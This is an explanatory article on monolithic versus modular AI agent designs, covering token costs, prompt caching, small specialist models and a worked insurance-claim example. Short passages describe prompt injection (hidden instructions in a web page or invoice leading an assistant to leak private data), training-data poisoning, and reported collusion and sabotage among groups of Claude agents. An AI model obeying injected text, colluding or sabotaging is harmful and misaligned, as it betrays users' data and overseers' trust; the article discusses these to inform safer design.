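# Monolithic and modular AI agents: cost, speed, errors and accountability when one large model does every step

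## The two designs and how they differ

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine, a database or a command line and seeing what they return. A task can take a handful of steps or hundreds. At each step, a model takes in the current state of the task and produces the next action. The builder can use one large general model for every step, or send different steps to different models and keep the large one for the hard parts. This choice affects how much a task costs, how long it takes, how often it goes wrong, and how easily anyone can find out why.

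### The agent loop

The core of an agent is a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, called the harness, sends it a prompt containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. The model only writes text, so the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool.

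A step is one pass through the loop, meaning one call to a model with its input and output, and a run is all the steps from request to result. Terminology in the field varies. GitHub's *Agent loop*, part of its Copilot documentation, uses "turn" for a single model call, while Bolin uses it for everything between a user's message and the agent's answer, which may include hundreds of tool calls.

Models read and write text as tokens, which are short pieces of text. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens. Providers charge by the token, with one rate for input (what the model reads) and a higher rate for output (what it writes). In late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which the company sells for demanding reasoning and long agent tasks, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Claude Haiku 5.5, meant for work like classification and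 extraction, costs $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. At these rates, output costs five times as much as input for both models, and Fable costs 80 times as much as Haiku. Much of the interest in mixing models comes from price gaps like this. Tool descriptions and tool results also count as input, so an agent's owner pays for the model to read them.

The text a model gets at a given step is its context. The model retains nothing between requests, so Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, re-sends the instructions, the earlier messages and every tool result so far with each request, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*. The context therefore grows with each step, and the model rereads the opening instructions every time. Mane (2026), in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, cites telemetry from the firm Vantage that attributes about 85% of the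 cost of a typical agent session to input tokens, the text the model reads. The context can't grow indefinitely, because every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens, input and output together, that one call can hold. When a run passes a set length, Codex replaces the record with a shorter summary and continues from that.

A model has to turn the prompt into an internal working state before it can write anything, and this is the part of handling input that takes the most computation, according to Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*. A prompt cache stores that state so that at the next step the provider's servers can load it and process only the newly added text. Anthropic charges a tenth of its usual input price or less for the stored part. The new prompt must match the stored one exactly from the first token, and the servers have to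 recompute everything after any change. The Codex team once lost the cache because of a bug that listed tools in an inconsistent order. According to Bolin, the computation for a run grows in proportion to its length when the cache works, and with the square of its length when it doesn't.

Each model has its own cache because the cache stores numbers that the model's own layers produced. If an agent switches models mid-run, the new model must process the whole record from scratch, even though the text is unchanged. An agent that stays with one model avoids this reprocessing, while one that mixes models may need it at every switch unless the new model gets only a short extract.

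### How many models, how many contexts

In the monolithic design, one large general model does every step of a run. It plans, calls the tools, extracts figures from documents, formats the result and checks it. In the modular design, different models do different steps. The builder can assign the models in advance or use a router, a component that chooses a model based on the step or request.

Modular systems usually include specialists, which are models trained or prompted for one narrow kind of step. These models are usually small. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a paper by NVIDIA researchers, defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers fast enough there to serve one user. The paper puts most models under 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) in that class as of 2025. The size limit changes with the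 hardware. By late 2026, Mane was running a 27-billion-parameter model on an NVIDIA desktop machine.

The NVIDIA researchers argue against the monolithic design, which they describe as standard in the industry. They point out that whenever an agent's code calls a language model, it can in principle call any language model. The model keeps no memory between steps, and the context holds the record it needs, so a different model could take the next step with little lost except the cache.

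The number of different models a system uses is separate from the number of contexts it keeps, though people often conflate the two under the name "multi-agent". In a single-agent system, one context holds the whole run. In a multi-agent system, several contexts, each with its own instructions and record, exchange messages. Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, formalize the distinction by writing each agent as a triple, $n_i = (b_i, p_i, \tau_i)$: a base model, a set of instructions and a set of tools. A workflow is homogeneous if all its agents share one base model, and heterogeneous if they use more than one. They observe that most existing multi-agent systems are homogeneous, with the same model acting as planner, reviewer and formatter under different instructions.

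Xu and colleagues also prove that a single agent can play every part of a homogeneous workflow in one conversation, taking on each role's instructions in turn, and produce the same distribution of transcripts. The proof assumes that the tools are deterministic, that the choice of who acts next depends only on the visible record, that the model picks its words by a fixed rule or with shared randomness, and that every role reads the same record. Real systems often violate the last assumption, because builders open a second context to keep material out of the first.

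Put together, the two questions give four combinations, and current coding products contain all of them:

- One model, one context. Codex, as Bolin describes it, runs one model on one growing record until the answer comes.
- One model, several contexts. Claude Code can hand a side task to a subagent, a helper with its own context that returns only a summary. In Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the subagent that researches a codebase before a plan runs by default on the same model as the main conversation.
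- Several models, one context. Claude Code has a setting called `opusplan`, under which the Opus model plans and the cheaper Sonnet model carries out the plan, both on the same record. Each change-over starts a fresh cache.
- Several models, several contexts. When a Claude subscriber's main conversation runs on Fable, the subagent that searches the code runs on Opus, and the helper that answers questions about Claude Code itself runs on Haiku.

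Whether an agent is monolithic or modular depends on how many different models it uses, not how many contexts it runs. One large model running in five contexts is still monolithic, while a single agent that passes one record back and forth between two models is modular. A comparison of one agent with five, all using the same model, can therefore show the effect of adding contexts but not whether a small model could handle some of the steps. If an experiment changes both the number of contexts and the choice of models, its results can't be attributed to either change alone.

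### Who does the orchestrating

A modular system also needs an orchestrator to divide the task, hand out the parts and collect the results. The orchestrator can be a model or an ordinary program. In Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, Schluntz and Zhang distinguish workflows, in which code written in advance fixes the path, from agents in a stricter sense, in which the model directs its own process. They recommend workflows for well-defined tasks where predictability matters, and agents for open-ended tasks where nobody can foresee the number of steps.

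The NVIDIA researchers make nearly the same distinction, using the terms "language model agency" when a model orchestrates the tool calls and "code agency" when a dedicated controller program does. Under code agency, the program calls models only for narrow jobs, such as extracting a date from a letter, and each model could be a specialist. The program itself uses no tokens and follows the same rules each time, but it can handle only the cases its programmer thought of. The choice between the designs therefore depends heavily on how regular the task is.

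### Where the designs are in use

Codex and Claude Code are both closer to the monolithic design. Anthropic advises users to pick a model at the start of a session and change as little as possible mid-task. Most of Claude Code's built-in subagents inherit the main conversation's model.

Other products moved towards routing in the second half of 2026. In July the coding tool Cursor added a router to its automatic mode that sends demanding work to the strongest models and the rest to cheaper ones. Cursor says it routes hundreds of millions of coding requests a week. In August the app-building service Replit gave all its users automatic model choice (*Intelligent Model Routing*, 2026), and company administrators can restrict which models the router uses. Replit reports the same output quality at 65% lower cost than the previous version of its own Max Mode, but does not say which models that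 mode used.

Cloudflare, which runs a gateway between applications and model providers, then released its Auto Router in public beta. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) reports that a classifier scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. On Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten points lower than that of Claude Opus 5.5, and it cost a third as much.

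Routers differ in how often they choose a model. At a gateway like Cloudflare's, each request is a single model call, so the router can pick a new model at every step. According to InfoQ, practitioners have asked how well its estimate of the stakes holds up over a long agent session. The worry is reasonable because a late step may look trivial on its own. Cursor trains its router to predict whether the user will be satisfied with the response to a message, so it probably chooses once per message. One model, not always the largest, would then do every step until the response.

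### An example: the insurance claim

For example, an agent might handle car insurance claims. A claimant sends in a form, a police report, a repair estimate and two invoices, and the agent has to produce a decision, a payment order if one is due, and a letter. A run takes 20 steps.

Six of the steps need judgement:

- planning what the claim requires
- deciding whether the policy covers the event
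- deciding whether the account of the accident fits the damage
- deciding whether to refer the claim to a fraud investigator
- setting the amount
- reviewing the decision before it goes out

The other 14 are routine. Five pull the relevant fields out of the five documents. Three look up the policy, the premium payments and any earlier claims, and two check that dates and totals agree. The last four fill in the insurer's paperwork: a cost summary, the payment order, the letter and the entry in the claim file.

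The split follows Mane's test for sorting steps into judgement and labour. A step is labour if someone can write its acceptance check before it runs. For example, a program can check that a copied total matches the invoice, but nobody can write a check in advance for whether a driver's account is believable. Mane warns that some steps look mechanical but contain a decision. A claim in which the form and the police report give different dates would produce such a step.

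The context starts with 8,000 tokens of instructions, including tool descriptions. Each step adds 1,000 tokens, of which 300 are the model's output and 700 are documents or tool results. The model therefore reads 8,000 tokens in the first step, 9,000 in the second and 27,000 in the last.

These figures are invented and deliberately round. Every step here is the same size, though real steps vary. The steps run one after another, quickly enough that the cache never expires, and none needs repeating. Nothing trims the record. All models here count tokens the same way, although in practice they can split the same text differently.

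In the monolithic version, one large model does all 20 steps in one context. In the modular version, the large model does the six judgement steps and a small model does the 14 routine ones. In some real systems the small model reads the whole record at each of its steps, while in others it reads only the document it has to work on. The cost depends heavily on this choice.

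## The argument for replacing one large model, and the replies

In the insurance example, 14 of the 20 steps are routine, and the insurer could give all of them to a small model. NVIDIA researchers make the fullest argument for doing so in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*. They claim that small models are powerful enough for the language work inside agents, that they suit this work better than large models, and that they are "necessarily" cheaper for the vast majority of calls. They would still use a large model for open conversation and general reasoning, but only "selectively and sparingly". Both sides can therefore accept an agent with a large model in it, but they disagree about which model should be the default.

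### The NVIDIA argument

The evidence that small models are capable enough comes from benchmarks. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models at commonsense reasoning and writing code. Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B, with 8 billion, beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at tool calling, which means choosing a tool and filling in its inputs correctly. The SmolLM2 models, none larger than 1.7 billion parameters, matched 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier.

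Much stronger large models have come out since, but the researchers only need small models to be good enough. Reading the total off an invoice doesn't get harder when a better large model appears. Better models remain useful for steps with no obvious limit on how well they can be done, such as judging whether a driver's story fits the damage. A bigger problem is that these benchmarks test abilities separately, so they don't show whether an agent still finishes its tasks after someone replaces the model at most of its steps.

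The claim about suitability starts from the premise that an agent uses few of a large model's abilities. Builders take a general-purpose model and restrict it with detailed instructions, a fixed set of tools and a carefully managed context. In the claims agent, the extraction step extracts the same fields from the same kinds of document every time. The NVIDIA researchers argue that a small model tuned for those instructions would do as well.

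They also argue that a specialist model can keep to a required format more reliably. A program usually reads the model's output, and a program that expects a date written as 2026-03-03 will fail if it gets "3 March". A general model has learned many formats and occasionally uses the wrong one, while a specialist can learn just one. Builders can get part of this benefit without a specialist by using constrained decoding, in which the serving software blocks any token that would break the required format. This works for models of any size.

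The researchers estimate that serving a 7-billion-parameter model takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. Retraining a small model takes a few hours on a graphics processor (GPU), so a team can correct its behaviour overnight. Each call the agent makes can also become a training example for the specialist model that will later handle calls of that kind.

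NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this question because it sells the hardware that models run on. The paper's examples include NVIDIA's small models Nemotron-H and Hymba, its serving software Dynamo, and ChatRTX, which runs models on consumer GPUs. A move to small models on local machines would bring NVIDIA more buyers outside the big data centres. But it stands to sell hardware either way, since the companies that serve large models also buy its chips.

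### Two objections from the same paper

The NVIDIA researchers answer several objections to their position. The one they meet most often is that the larger of two models from the same generation will always do better at a language task, however narrow. It draws on scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how models improve as their size, data and training computation grow. It also draws on a hypothesis that large models have a "semantic hub", an internal representation that connects meanings across languages and kinds of input, and that small models lack the capacity for one.

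Proponents of small models reply that scaling studies keep the model's architecture fixed, whereas small models can use designs that suit their size. Those studies also leave out fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task). And because a small model needs less compute per word, it can write out more reasoning before it answers. These replies are reasonable, and a builder can test them by comparing a large and a small model on the step in question.

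Their reply about the semantic hub is weaker. They argue that agents break problems into subtasks so simple that general understanding adds little. But something has to divide the problem, and in the claims agent the large model does this in the planning step. A subtask is also simple only if the planner passes on all the information needed to do it.

The other main objection is that centralized serving may cancel the price advantage of specialist models. A GPU costs the same per hour whether it is busy or idle. A provider with a popular general model keeps its GPUs busy by pooling requests from thousands of customers, while an insurer's private specialist model may sit idle all night. Suppose the specialist is 20 times cheaper per token when both models run at full load. If its GPU is busy only 5% of the time, each token costs 20 times more than at full load, so the advantage disappears.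 The insurer also has to pay people to keep the system running.

The researchers accept this objection as valid. They write that the economics are "highly case-specific" and that "the jury is still out", though they expect better scheduling software and falling set-up costs to help small models. That uncertainty is hard to reconcile with their claim that small models are *necessarily* cheaper.

The objection applies mainly to specialist models that a company trains and hosts for itself. Anthropic can pool requests for its cheap Haiku model as it does for Fable. An insurer can therefore rent a cheap model by the token for its routine steps, but it gives up some of the fine-tuning that the NVIDIA argument relies on.

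The researchers argue that small models are good enough for agent work and that inertia explains why most agents don't use them. Investment in the infrastructure for hosting large models reached $57 billion in 2024, about ten times the size of the market for paid access to those models. Developers of small models also tune them for general benchmarks instead of agent work, and small models get less press coverage. The researchers admit that the industry's head start with large models could prove decisive.

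### Judges, routers and the case for specialists

The NVIDIA argument concerns one builder choosing models for one agent. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes something closer to a market, drawing on the thousands of specialized models that developers have already published on sites such as Hugging Face. In this system, called "expert orchestration", models called judges score all the specialized models on qualities that users care about, such as factual accuracy, legality or bias. A router then uses the scores, the prices and the user's preferences to choose a model for each request or part of a request. A legal question might go to a model trained on recent case law, and the user could see which model was chosen.

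Advocates of specialist models argue that no single model can be best at everything, partly because training a model to fix one weakness often damages something else. With specialists, a developer can repair the legal model without touching the medical one. A small company could also find customers by being best at one thing, since the router would send them to its model.

The scheme depends heavily on the judges. Quirke and colleagues cite experiments on cascades, which try models one at a time until an answer scores well enough. The quality of a cascade varied greatly with the quality of its judge. Recognizing good legal reasoning may also take a model about as capable as the one the scheme is meant to replace. Quirke and colleagues acknowledge that routing can add delay, and that whoever controls the router could become the next dominant company. They answer the objection that general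 models with tools are already good enough by saying that specialists "consistently outperform generalists" in high-stakes fields, but they cite no comparison at that point. Six of the ten authors work at Martian, a company that sells model routing.

In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) argue for specialised systems on security and engineering grounds. They call a system general if outside users can ask it to do many different tasks. Building one takes huge amounts of mixed data from the web, where private or malicious material is hard to find and remove. More parameters also give an attacker more opportunity to bias the model with planted training data that doesn't stand out.

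A narrow component is easier to test and to contain. Proponents of modular agents cite SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Because it does only one thing, cryptographers could study it for decades, and it is now part of almost all complex software. Engineers can also give a narrow component only the access it needs. If someone hides instructions in an invoice, a model that can read the invoice but can't send email or make payments has few ways to do harm.

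The comparison with SHA-256 is limited because that function has an exact specification, which defines one correct output for every input. El-Mhamdi and colleagues admit that nobody can write such a specification for translating a text or drafting an email. A small language model with a narrow task is still a trained model, so tests can estimate how often it fails but can't prove that it works.

They also discuss Stein's paradox, a statistical argument for generality. Someone estimating three or more unrelated quantities can get a lower total expected error by estimating them together than by treating each one separately, whatever the true values are. This suggests that a model should learn from all kinds of data at once. They reply that joint learning can take far more computation and assumes that all the data is safe to learn from. The guarantee also covers only the total, so the estimate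 of any one quantity can get worse, which matters to a buyer who needs only one task done. In practice the paradox is a weak argument against today's specialists, because many of them are general models that developers have trained further.

Both papers use David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, under which a less able producer still adds to total output by specializing in what it does least badly. The theory works for people and countries because the abler party has limited time, but a provider with enough computing power can run more copies of a large model. For AI models, the theory therefore depends mostly on the price of computation.

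El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that designers can also make tools too specialized. A tool that fits one set of circumstances too closely may stop working when they change. For example, an extractor trained on one garage's estimates might fail when the garage redesigns its form.

### The safety argument

In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue for replacing the large model on safety grounds. They say that a large general model combines coding, planning, persuasion and broad knowledge, and that scaling it up also makes it better at manipulation and scheming. Removing the harmful abilities without damaging the useful ones is difficult. They would rather build systems from components with deliberately limited knowledge, abilities and access, and let people inspect the messages between them. They accept that such a system will have less general ability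 for the same computing power.

Supporters of replacing the large model give the example of an office assistant that can read private data, open untrusted web pages and send messages. A web page with hidden instructions could get it to send the private data to a stranger. Splitting the three powers between separate agents makes this much harder. But the protection comes from limiting permissions, so a company could also get it by running the same large model in three contexts with different access. Different models are necessary only if no component should have the full range of dangerous abilities.

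An agent built to save money wouldn't meet that requirement. In the claims example, the large model still handles the steps that need judgement, so the system still has all of that model's abilities. Hyland and colleagues recognize this problem, writing that if the orchestrator is a fully general model with access to everything, the designers have "reintroduced the monolith at a higher level". They suggest orchestrators with narrow mandates, several orchestrators that check one another, and human decisions in critical cases. They also concede that useful and dangerous abilities may be impossible to separate, since good planning contributes to both. In that case, they suggest separating planning from execution and proposals from approval, which is again done through permissions.

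Groups of agents can also fail in ways that a single agent can't. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments on groups of Claude agents. The agents were all general models, so the experiments don't directly test Hyland and colleagues' proposal. Anthropic found that agents could work together efficiently when they treated each other as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but had trouble when they had to deal with each other as long-lived peers. A small model that receives a document and returns five fields is much more like a tool than a peer.

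### The case for one model

The best-known defence of the single agent is *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, a June 2025 essay by Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Its first principle, according to the summary *Cognition / Devin*, is to share the full record of an agent's work, because a helper that gets only a short message misses the decisions behind it. The other is that every action involves decisions nobody has written down, so two agents working in parallel may make decisions that conflict. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025), a write-up of a session with Yan, compares the result to a game of telephone, in which information gets lost with each retelling.

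Most of Yan's argument concerns the number of contexts, but Yan also discusses a hand-over between models. Coding tools used to have a large model describe an edit in words and a small model rewrite the file from that description. Even this seemingly mechanical job depended on knowing what the large model meant, and the small model often misread slightly ambiguous instructions. Builders went back to having one model decide on the edit and make it.

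Defenders of one model also argue that it saves work. The team writes instructions for and tests only one model, and needs no format for passing work between models. When a better model comes out, the team can switch to it, and every step may improve at once. A team with five specialist models has to decide whether to retrain each one on a newer base model, and then test each one again. The NVIDIA researchers can reply that retraining takes only a night, but the team would still have to check whether the new version is better. A single-model agent also has no router that could send a hard step to a weak model.

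Measurements give some support to keeping a single agent, though they concern splitting work across contexts rather than across models. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) found that teams of agents cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as one agent on a coding benchmark, and that the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of four settings.

Cognition has since changed its position, announcing in April 2026 that "the landscape is different" and that Devin now used several agents for some kinds of work. According to *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), ZenML's summary of Yan's follow-up article, the company still recommends that only one agent write code at a time, while others advise or review. On Devin's product page, Cognition now advertises that the agent "mixes and matches models".

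GitHub has also built a modular system. Franzen (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Fusion mixes models to achieve near-Opus 5.5 coding performance*, describes how it routes requests among models and coordinates them within a task, at about half the cost of a leading single-model agent. It combines large models from Anthropic and OpenAI, whereas NVIDIA's researchers propose using small specialist models.

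Frontier laboratories earn more when a customer uses an expensive model for every step, which is a reason for caution when they recommend staying with one. They also sell cheap models, so they lose less revenue when a customer moves the routine steps to one of those than when the customer moves them to a free model on its own hardware.

### Simple steps and costly errors

Even if the NVIDIA researchers are right that most steps in an agent's work are simple, a builder may not be able to tell in advance which ones they are, and mistakes in them may still do considerable harm.

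For example, one step in the claims agent extracts the accident date from the police report. In one claim, the report gives 2 March as the accident date and 3 March as the filing date. The claimant's policy began on 3 March, and the claimant gave that as the accident date on the form. A small model returns 3 March. The output is in the right format and matches the form, so it passes the check that the dates agree. The agent then pays for an accident that happened before the policy started.

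Beforehand, this step looked no harder than hundreds of others with the same instructions and the same kind of document, so a builder who assigns models by type of step would have given it to the small model. A router would probably have done the same unless it analyzed the report closely enough to identify the two dates, which would have been much of the step's work. The large model could make this mistake too, but if its context includes the whole claim, it has the policy's start date and is more likely to detect that something is wrong.

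The small model could instead ask for help when a step turns out to be hard. Cognition tried this with SWE-1.5, its fast coding model, which could consult the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. ZenML reports that Cognition judged SWE-1.5 "not good enough" for the main role because it was weak at knowing when to ask and what to ask about. Its successor, SWE-1.6, did better but still fell short of what Cognition wanted. The arrangement worked well when both models were strong. Cognition had a commercial reason to praise its own models, so its criticism of them is more believable. But this evidence comes from coding, and a model that only extracts dates might more easily learn to recognize an unusual document.

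Whether a mistake matters depends on what it costs. Let $s$ be the money saved by using the small model for a step, $\delta$ the increase in the probability of an error that nothing later catches, and $L$ the average loss from such an error. The swap pays only if

$$s > \delta L.$$

Suppose the small model saves two cents a step. If the insurer spends a dollar fixing each uncaught error in the cost summary, the swap saves money as long as it adds fewer than one such error per 50 steps. If a wrong accident date costs the insurer $2,000, the limit falls to one error per 100,000 steps. The insurer would have to test the model on hundreds of thousands of reports to confirm a rate that low.

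These figures are invented, and $\delta$ can be negative, since a specialist trained on police reports might confuse the two dates less often than a general model does. The insurer would then save money and make fewer mistakes. Recording every call, as the NVIDIA researchers propose, would give the insurer data for estimating $\delta$ on ordinary reports. A specialist trained on those records will have seen very few reports filed on the day the policy began, because such reports are rare.

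## What each design costs per task

Estimates of the savings from moving a step to a small model can be several times too high if they multiply the step's tokens by the difference between the two models' list prices. This is because most of an agent's bill is for rereading text, and providers charge much less for text already in the prompt cache.

### Paying to read the same record

Suppose an agent's context starts with $c_0$ tokens and grows by $g$ tokens at each step. Over $T$ steps, the model reads

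$$S = c_0T + g\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

tokens. The claims agent starts with 8,000 tokens and adds 1,000 per step, so over 20 steps it reads 350,000. The record at the last step is only 27,000 tokens long, and the model has written just 6,000. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so a 40-step run would read 1.1 million tokens, about three times as many.

Even small bits of text become expensive when the model rereads them at every step. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* describes removing line numbers that the company's agent's file-reading tool added but nothing used any more. This cut the cost of running the model by about 5% in offline tests.

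Mane cites two figures for the size of the effect. One comes from a 2026 paper by Bai, Huang and colleagues. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* tested eight models on 500 real software issues, four times each. An average task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code, and 3,500 times as many as a one-round reasoning problem. The three kinds of task came from separate datasets, so the ratios reflect larger tasks as well as the tokens added by the loop.

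The other is the 85% share of a session's cost that goes to input, mentioned earlier. Mane calls this telemetry, but the original article, Harding's *The Hidden Cost Driver in Agentic Coding*, presents it as an illustrative calculation. Harding assumes a 50-step session with about a million input tokens and 40,000 output tokens, which cost $5 and $1 at Claude Opus 4.6 prices. The calculation charges every input token at the full price, as if there were no cache.

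Input takes a similar share of the cost in real sessions, but for a different reason. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex for their own work. At list prices, cached reads made up 59.5% of the cost, new input 29.2% and output 11.2%. At the median step, the model read about 119,000 tokens from the cache and 875 new ones, and wrote 214. Each cached token was cheap, but there were so many that they cost more than new input and output combined. Input's total share was therefore close to 89%, even with the cache working well. These coding sessions had very long records, and an agent with shorter records would spend relatively more on output.

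### What a shared cache saves

In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Xu and colleagues compare the cost of running a workflow with and without a shared cache. Let $L_t$ be the length of the record at step $t$, $\Delta L_t$ the part added since the previous step, and $\text{gen}_t$ the text the model writes. If each agent in the workflow processes its record from scratch, then

$$C_{\text{multi}} \propto \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(L_t + \text{gen}_t\right).$$

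If one model does every step and keeps its cache, then

$$C_{\text{single}} \propto \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\Delta L_t + \text{gen}_t\right).$$

For the claims agent, the input part of the first sum is 350,000 tokens and that of the second is 27,000. The second formula treats cached text as free, which is roughly right for the computation but wrong for the bill. If $p$ is the input price, $c$ the fraction of it charged for cached text, and $N$ the length of the final record, the input bill is

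$$p\,[N + c\,(S-N)].$$

When $c$ is 0.1, the claims agent costs the equivalent of 59,300 tokens. The quadratic term remains but is a tenth as large.

*Don't Break the Cache* (2026) found that caching cut costs by 41% to 80% across 500 agent sessions with models from three providers. Kumar and Pandey (2026), in *TurnCost*, recalculated the cost of 600 published coding runs and found that ignoring the cache overstated that cost about sevenfold. That figure assumes that 98.6% of input comes from the cache. If caching is only 75% as efficient, the overstatement falls to 2.4 times. Zhu and colleagues measured a hit rate of 95.7% in real use.

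Several routing studies calculate the savings from modular agents against a baseline cost that ignores caching. Kumar and Pandey found this method in three of the five systems they checked.

### One model playing every part

The cost formulas support a result introduced earlier: one agent can play all the roles in a workflow whose agents share a model. Write $H_T$ for the full transcript after $T$ steps. The proposition is that

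$$H_T^{\text{single}} \stackrel{d}{=} H_T^{\text{multi}},$$

meaning that both arrangements produce each possible transcript with the same probability, under the conditions given earlier. The proof goes step by step. If the records match so far, both arrangements choose the same role and send the same model the same text, so the next entry has the same distribution too.

Xu and colleagues add each new role's instructions at the end of the conversation, because replacing the instructions at the start would lose the cache.

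They tested the idea with GPT-4o mini on six benchmarks covering code, mathematics and reading questions. AFlow, an existing method that searches automatically for a good workflow, produced one set of workflows. Their own method, OneFlow, produced another. It uses one model to propose changes to a workflow and a second to criticize them and cut their cost. Adding up the costs for all six benchmarks gives:

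| Workflow | Separate agents | One agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| AFlow | $6.28 | $4.09 |
| OneFlow | $2.14 | $1.71 |

Running a workflow in one conversation, so that its steps share a cache, cut the cost by 35% for AFlow's workflows and 20% for OneFlow's. Scores mostly stayed within two points, although AFlow's score on the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA fell from 72.1 to 68.4. Switching from AFlow's workflows to OneFlow's, which had fewer agents and used less text, saved more, about two thirds.

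The single-agent costs in the table are simulated. GPT-4o mini is a closed model, so Xu and colleagues charged once for every token in each final conversation. A real bill would also include cached reads, so the actual saving would be smaller. They could run the cache themselves with Qwen-3 8B, whose weights are public. In that test, moving AFlow's workflow into one conversation raised average input from 2,302 to 3,269 tokens, because each role also had to read earlier roles' work. The separate agents hadn't all read the same record, so this comparison doesn't exactly meet the proposition's conditions.

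The proposition doesn't cover workflows that mix models. The savings don't carry over to them, because different models can't share a cache. Xu and colleagues tested one such setup, in which AFlow could use both GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. It cost $6.40 across the six benchmarks, compared with $1.71 for OneFlow with one agent. The single agent scored higher on two benchmarks and lower on four, by at most 3.8 points. This is weak evidence against mixing models, since the search ran for only 20 rounds and neither model was a specialist. Xu and colleagues still expect well-designed mixtures to be useful, with a small model for simple tasks and a stronger one for hard tasks.

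Some researchers are trying to get around the limit by converting one model's cache into a form another model can use. According to *Unified AI Gateway* (2026), this can be faster than processing the text again if the conversion takes little enough computation, but mismatches between the models can introduce errors.

### The bill for the insurance claim

The claims example shows how much the cost per task depends on the cache. Suppose the large model costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and the small model costs a tenth as much. For each model, cached input costs a tenth of the normal input price, and storing text in the cache is free. The large model takes the six judgement steps, which are spread evenly through the run at steps 1, 5, 9, 12, 16 and 20. For now, both models read the whole record.

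Without a cache, the monolithic run costs $1.52, with $1.40 for input and $0.12 for output. In the modular run, the large model reads 105,000 tokens and the small model reads 245,000. The modular run costs $0.56 in total, 63% less than the monolithic run.

With a cache, the monolithic run's input costs $0.108 for 27,000 tokens at full price and $0.129 for 323,000 at the cached price. Output still costs $0.12, which is now a third of the $0.36 total.

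The modular run costs $0.20 if both models keep their caches. Each model has to read nearly the whole record once at full price because neither can use the other's cache. When the large model is called again after a gap, only what was added to the record since its last call is billed at full price. The large model costs 17.5 cents and the small model 2.8 cents, so even a free small model would save less than 3 cents more.

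The result reverses if the large model's cache expires between calls in the modular run. The provider then charges full price for all 105,000 tokens, and that run costs $0.48, a third more than the monolithic run with its cache intact.

With a five-minute cache, the modular design is worse off only if the gaps between consecutive steps are short but the routine steps between two large-model calls add up to more than five minutes. A monolithic run avoids this because the large model uses its cache at every step, which keeps it from expiring. If the agent stops for ten minutes while someone approves a payment, the cache expires in both designs.

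This is probably uncommon when no person is involved. Zhu and colleagues found that cache misses started after five idle minutes, and that almost every step missed after an hour. In their data, 88% of consecutive calls came less than a minute apart (*The Storage View Of KV Cache*, 2026). An average step took about 28 seconds including its tools, so a gap of four average steps would last less than two minutes. A slow database or a long queue could still extend the gap past five minutes.

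The insurer can lower the cost of the modular run in two ways. The first is to group the judgement steps. If the large model took steps 1, 12 to 15, and 20, it would start without a cache three times instead of six, and the run would cost about $0.32. The second is to pay for longer storage. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes and twice the input price to store it for an hour. At those rates, the modular run would cost $0.31 with an hour-long cache for the large model, and the monolithic run would cost $0.38 with a five-minute cache.

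### Current prices

The illustrative prices match OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 Sol, which costs $4 for input, $0.40 for cached input and $20 for output. GPT-6 Astra, at $10, $1 and $50, and GPT-6 Sol, at $2, $0.20 and $10, have the same price ratios. Cached input is cheaper relative to ordinary input with Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a cached price of $0.20, which is a fortieth of the $8 input price rather than a tenth.

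The table shows the claim recalculated for two current pairs of models. It excludes charges for storing text in the cache. For Haiku 5.5, the calculation uses an assumed cached price of a tenth of the standard input price, which is Anthropic's usual rate.

| Claims run | Illustrative prices | Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Monolithic, no cache | $1.52 | $3.04 | $3.80 |
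| Modular, no cache | $0.56 | $0.94 | $1.67 |
| Monolithic, warm cache | $0.36 | $0.52 | $0.89 |
| Modular, both caches warm | $0.20 | $0.31 | $0.58 |
| Modular, large model's cache expired | $0.48 | $0.92 | $1.28 |

With warm caches, the modular run saves between 35% and 43% in all three columns. Haiku costs an eightieth as much as Fable, but using it doesn't save much more, because most of the remaining bill is for Fable's own steps. Anthropic's charge for five-minute storage would add about 5 cents to each warm run with Fable.

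A small model may also lose its cache, or have none because the agent uses it only once. Kumar and Pandey show that handing a step and the whole record to a cheaper model then saves money on input only if that model's full input price is lower than the large model's *cached* price. At the illustrative prices both are $0.40, so the input bill doesn't change. If the small model had no cache at each of its 14 steps, the run would cost $0.28, and the whole saving would come from cheaper output.

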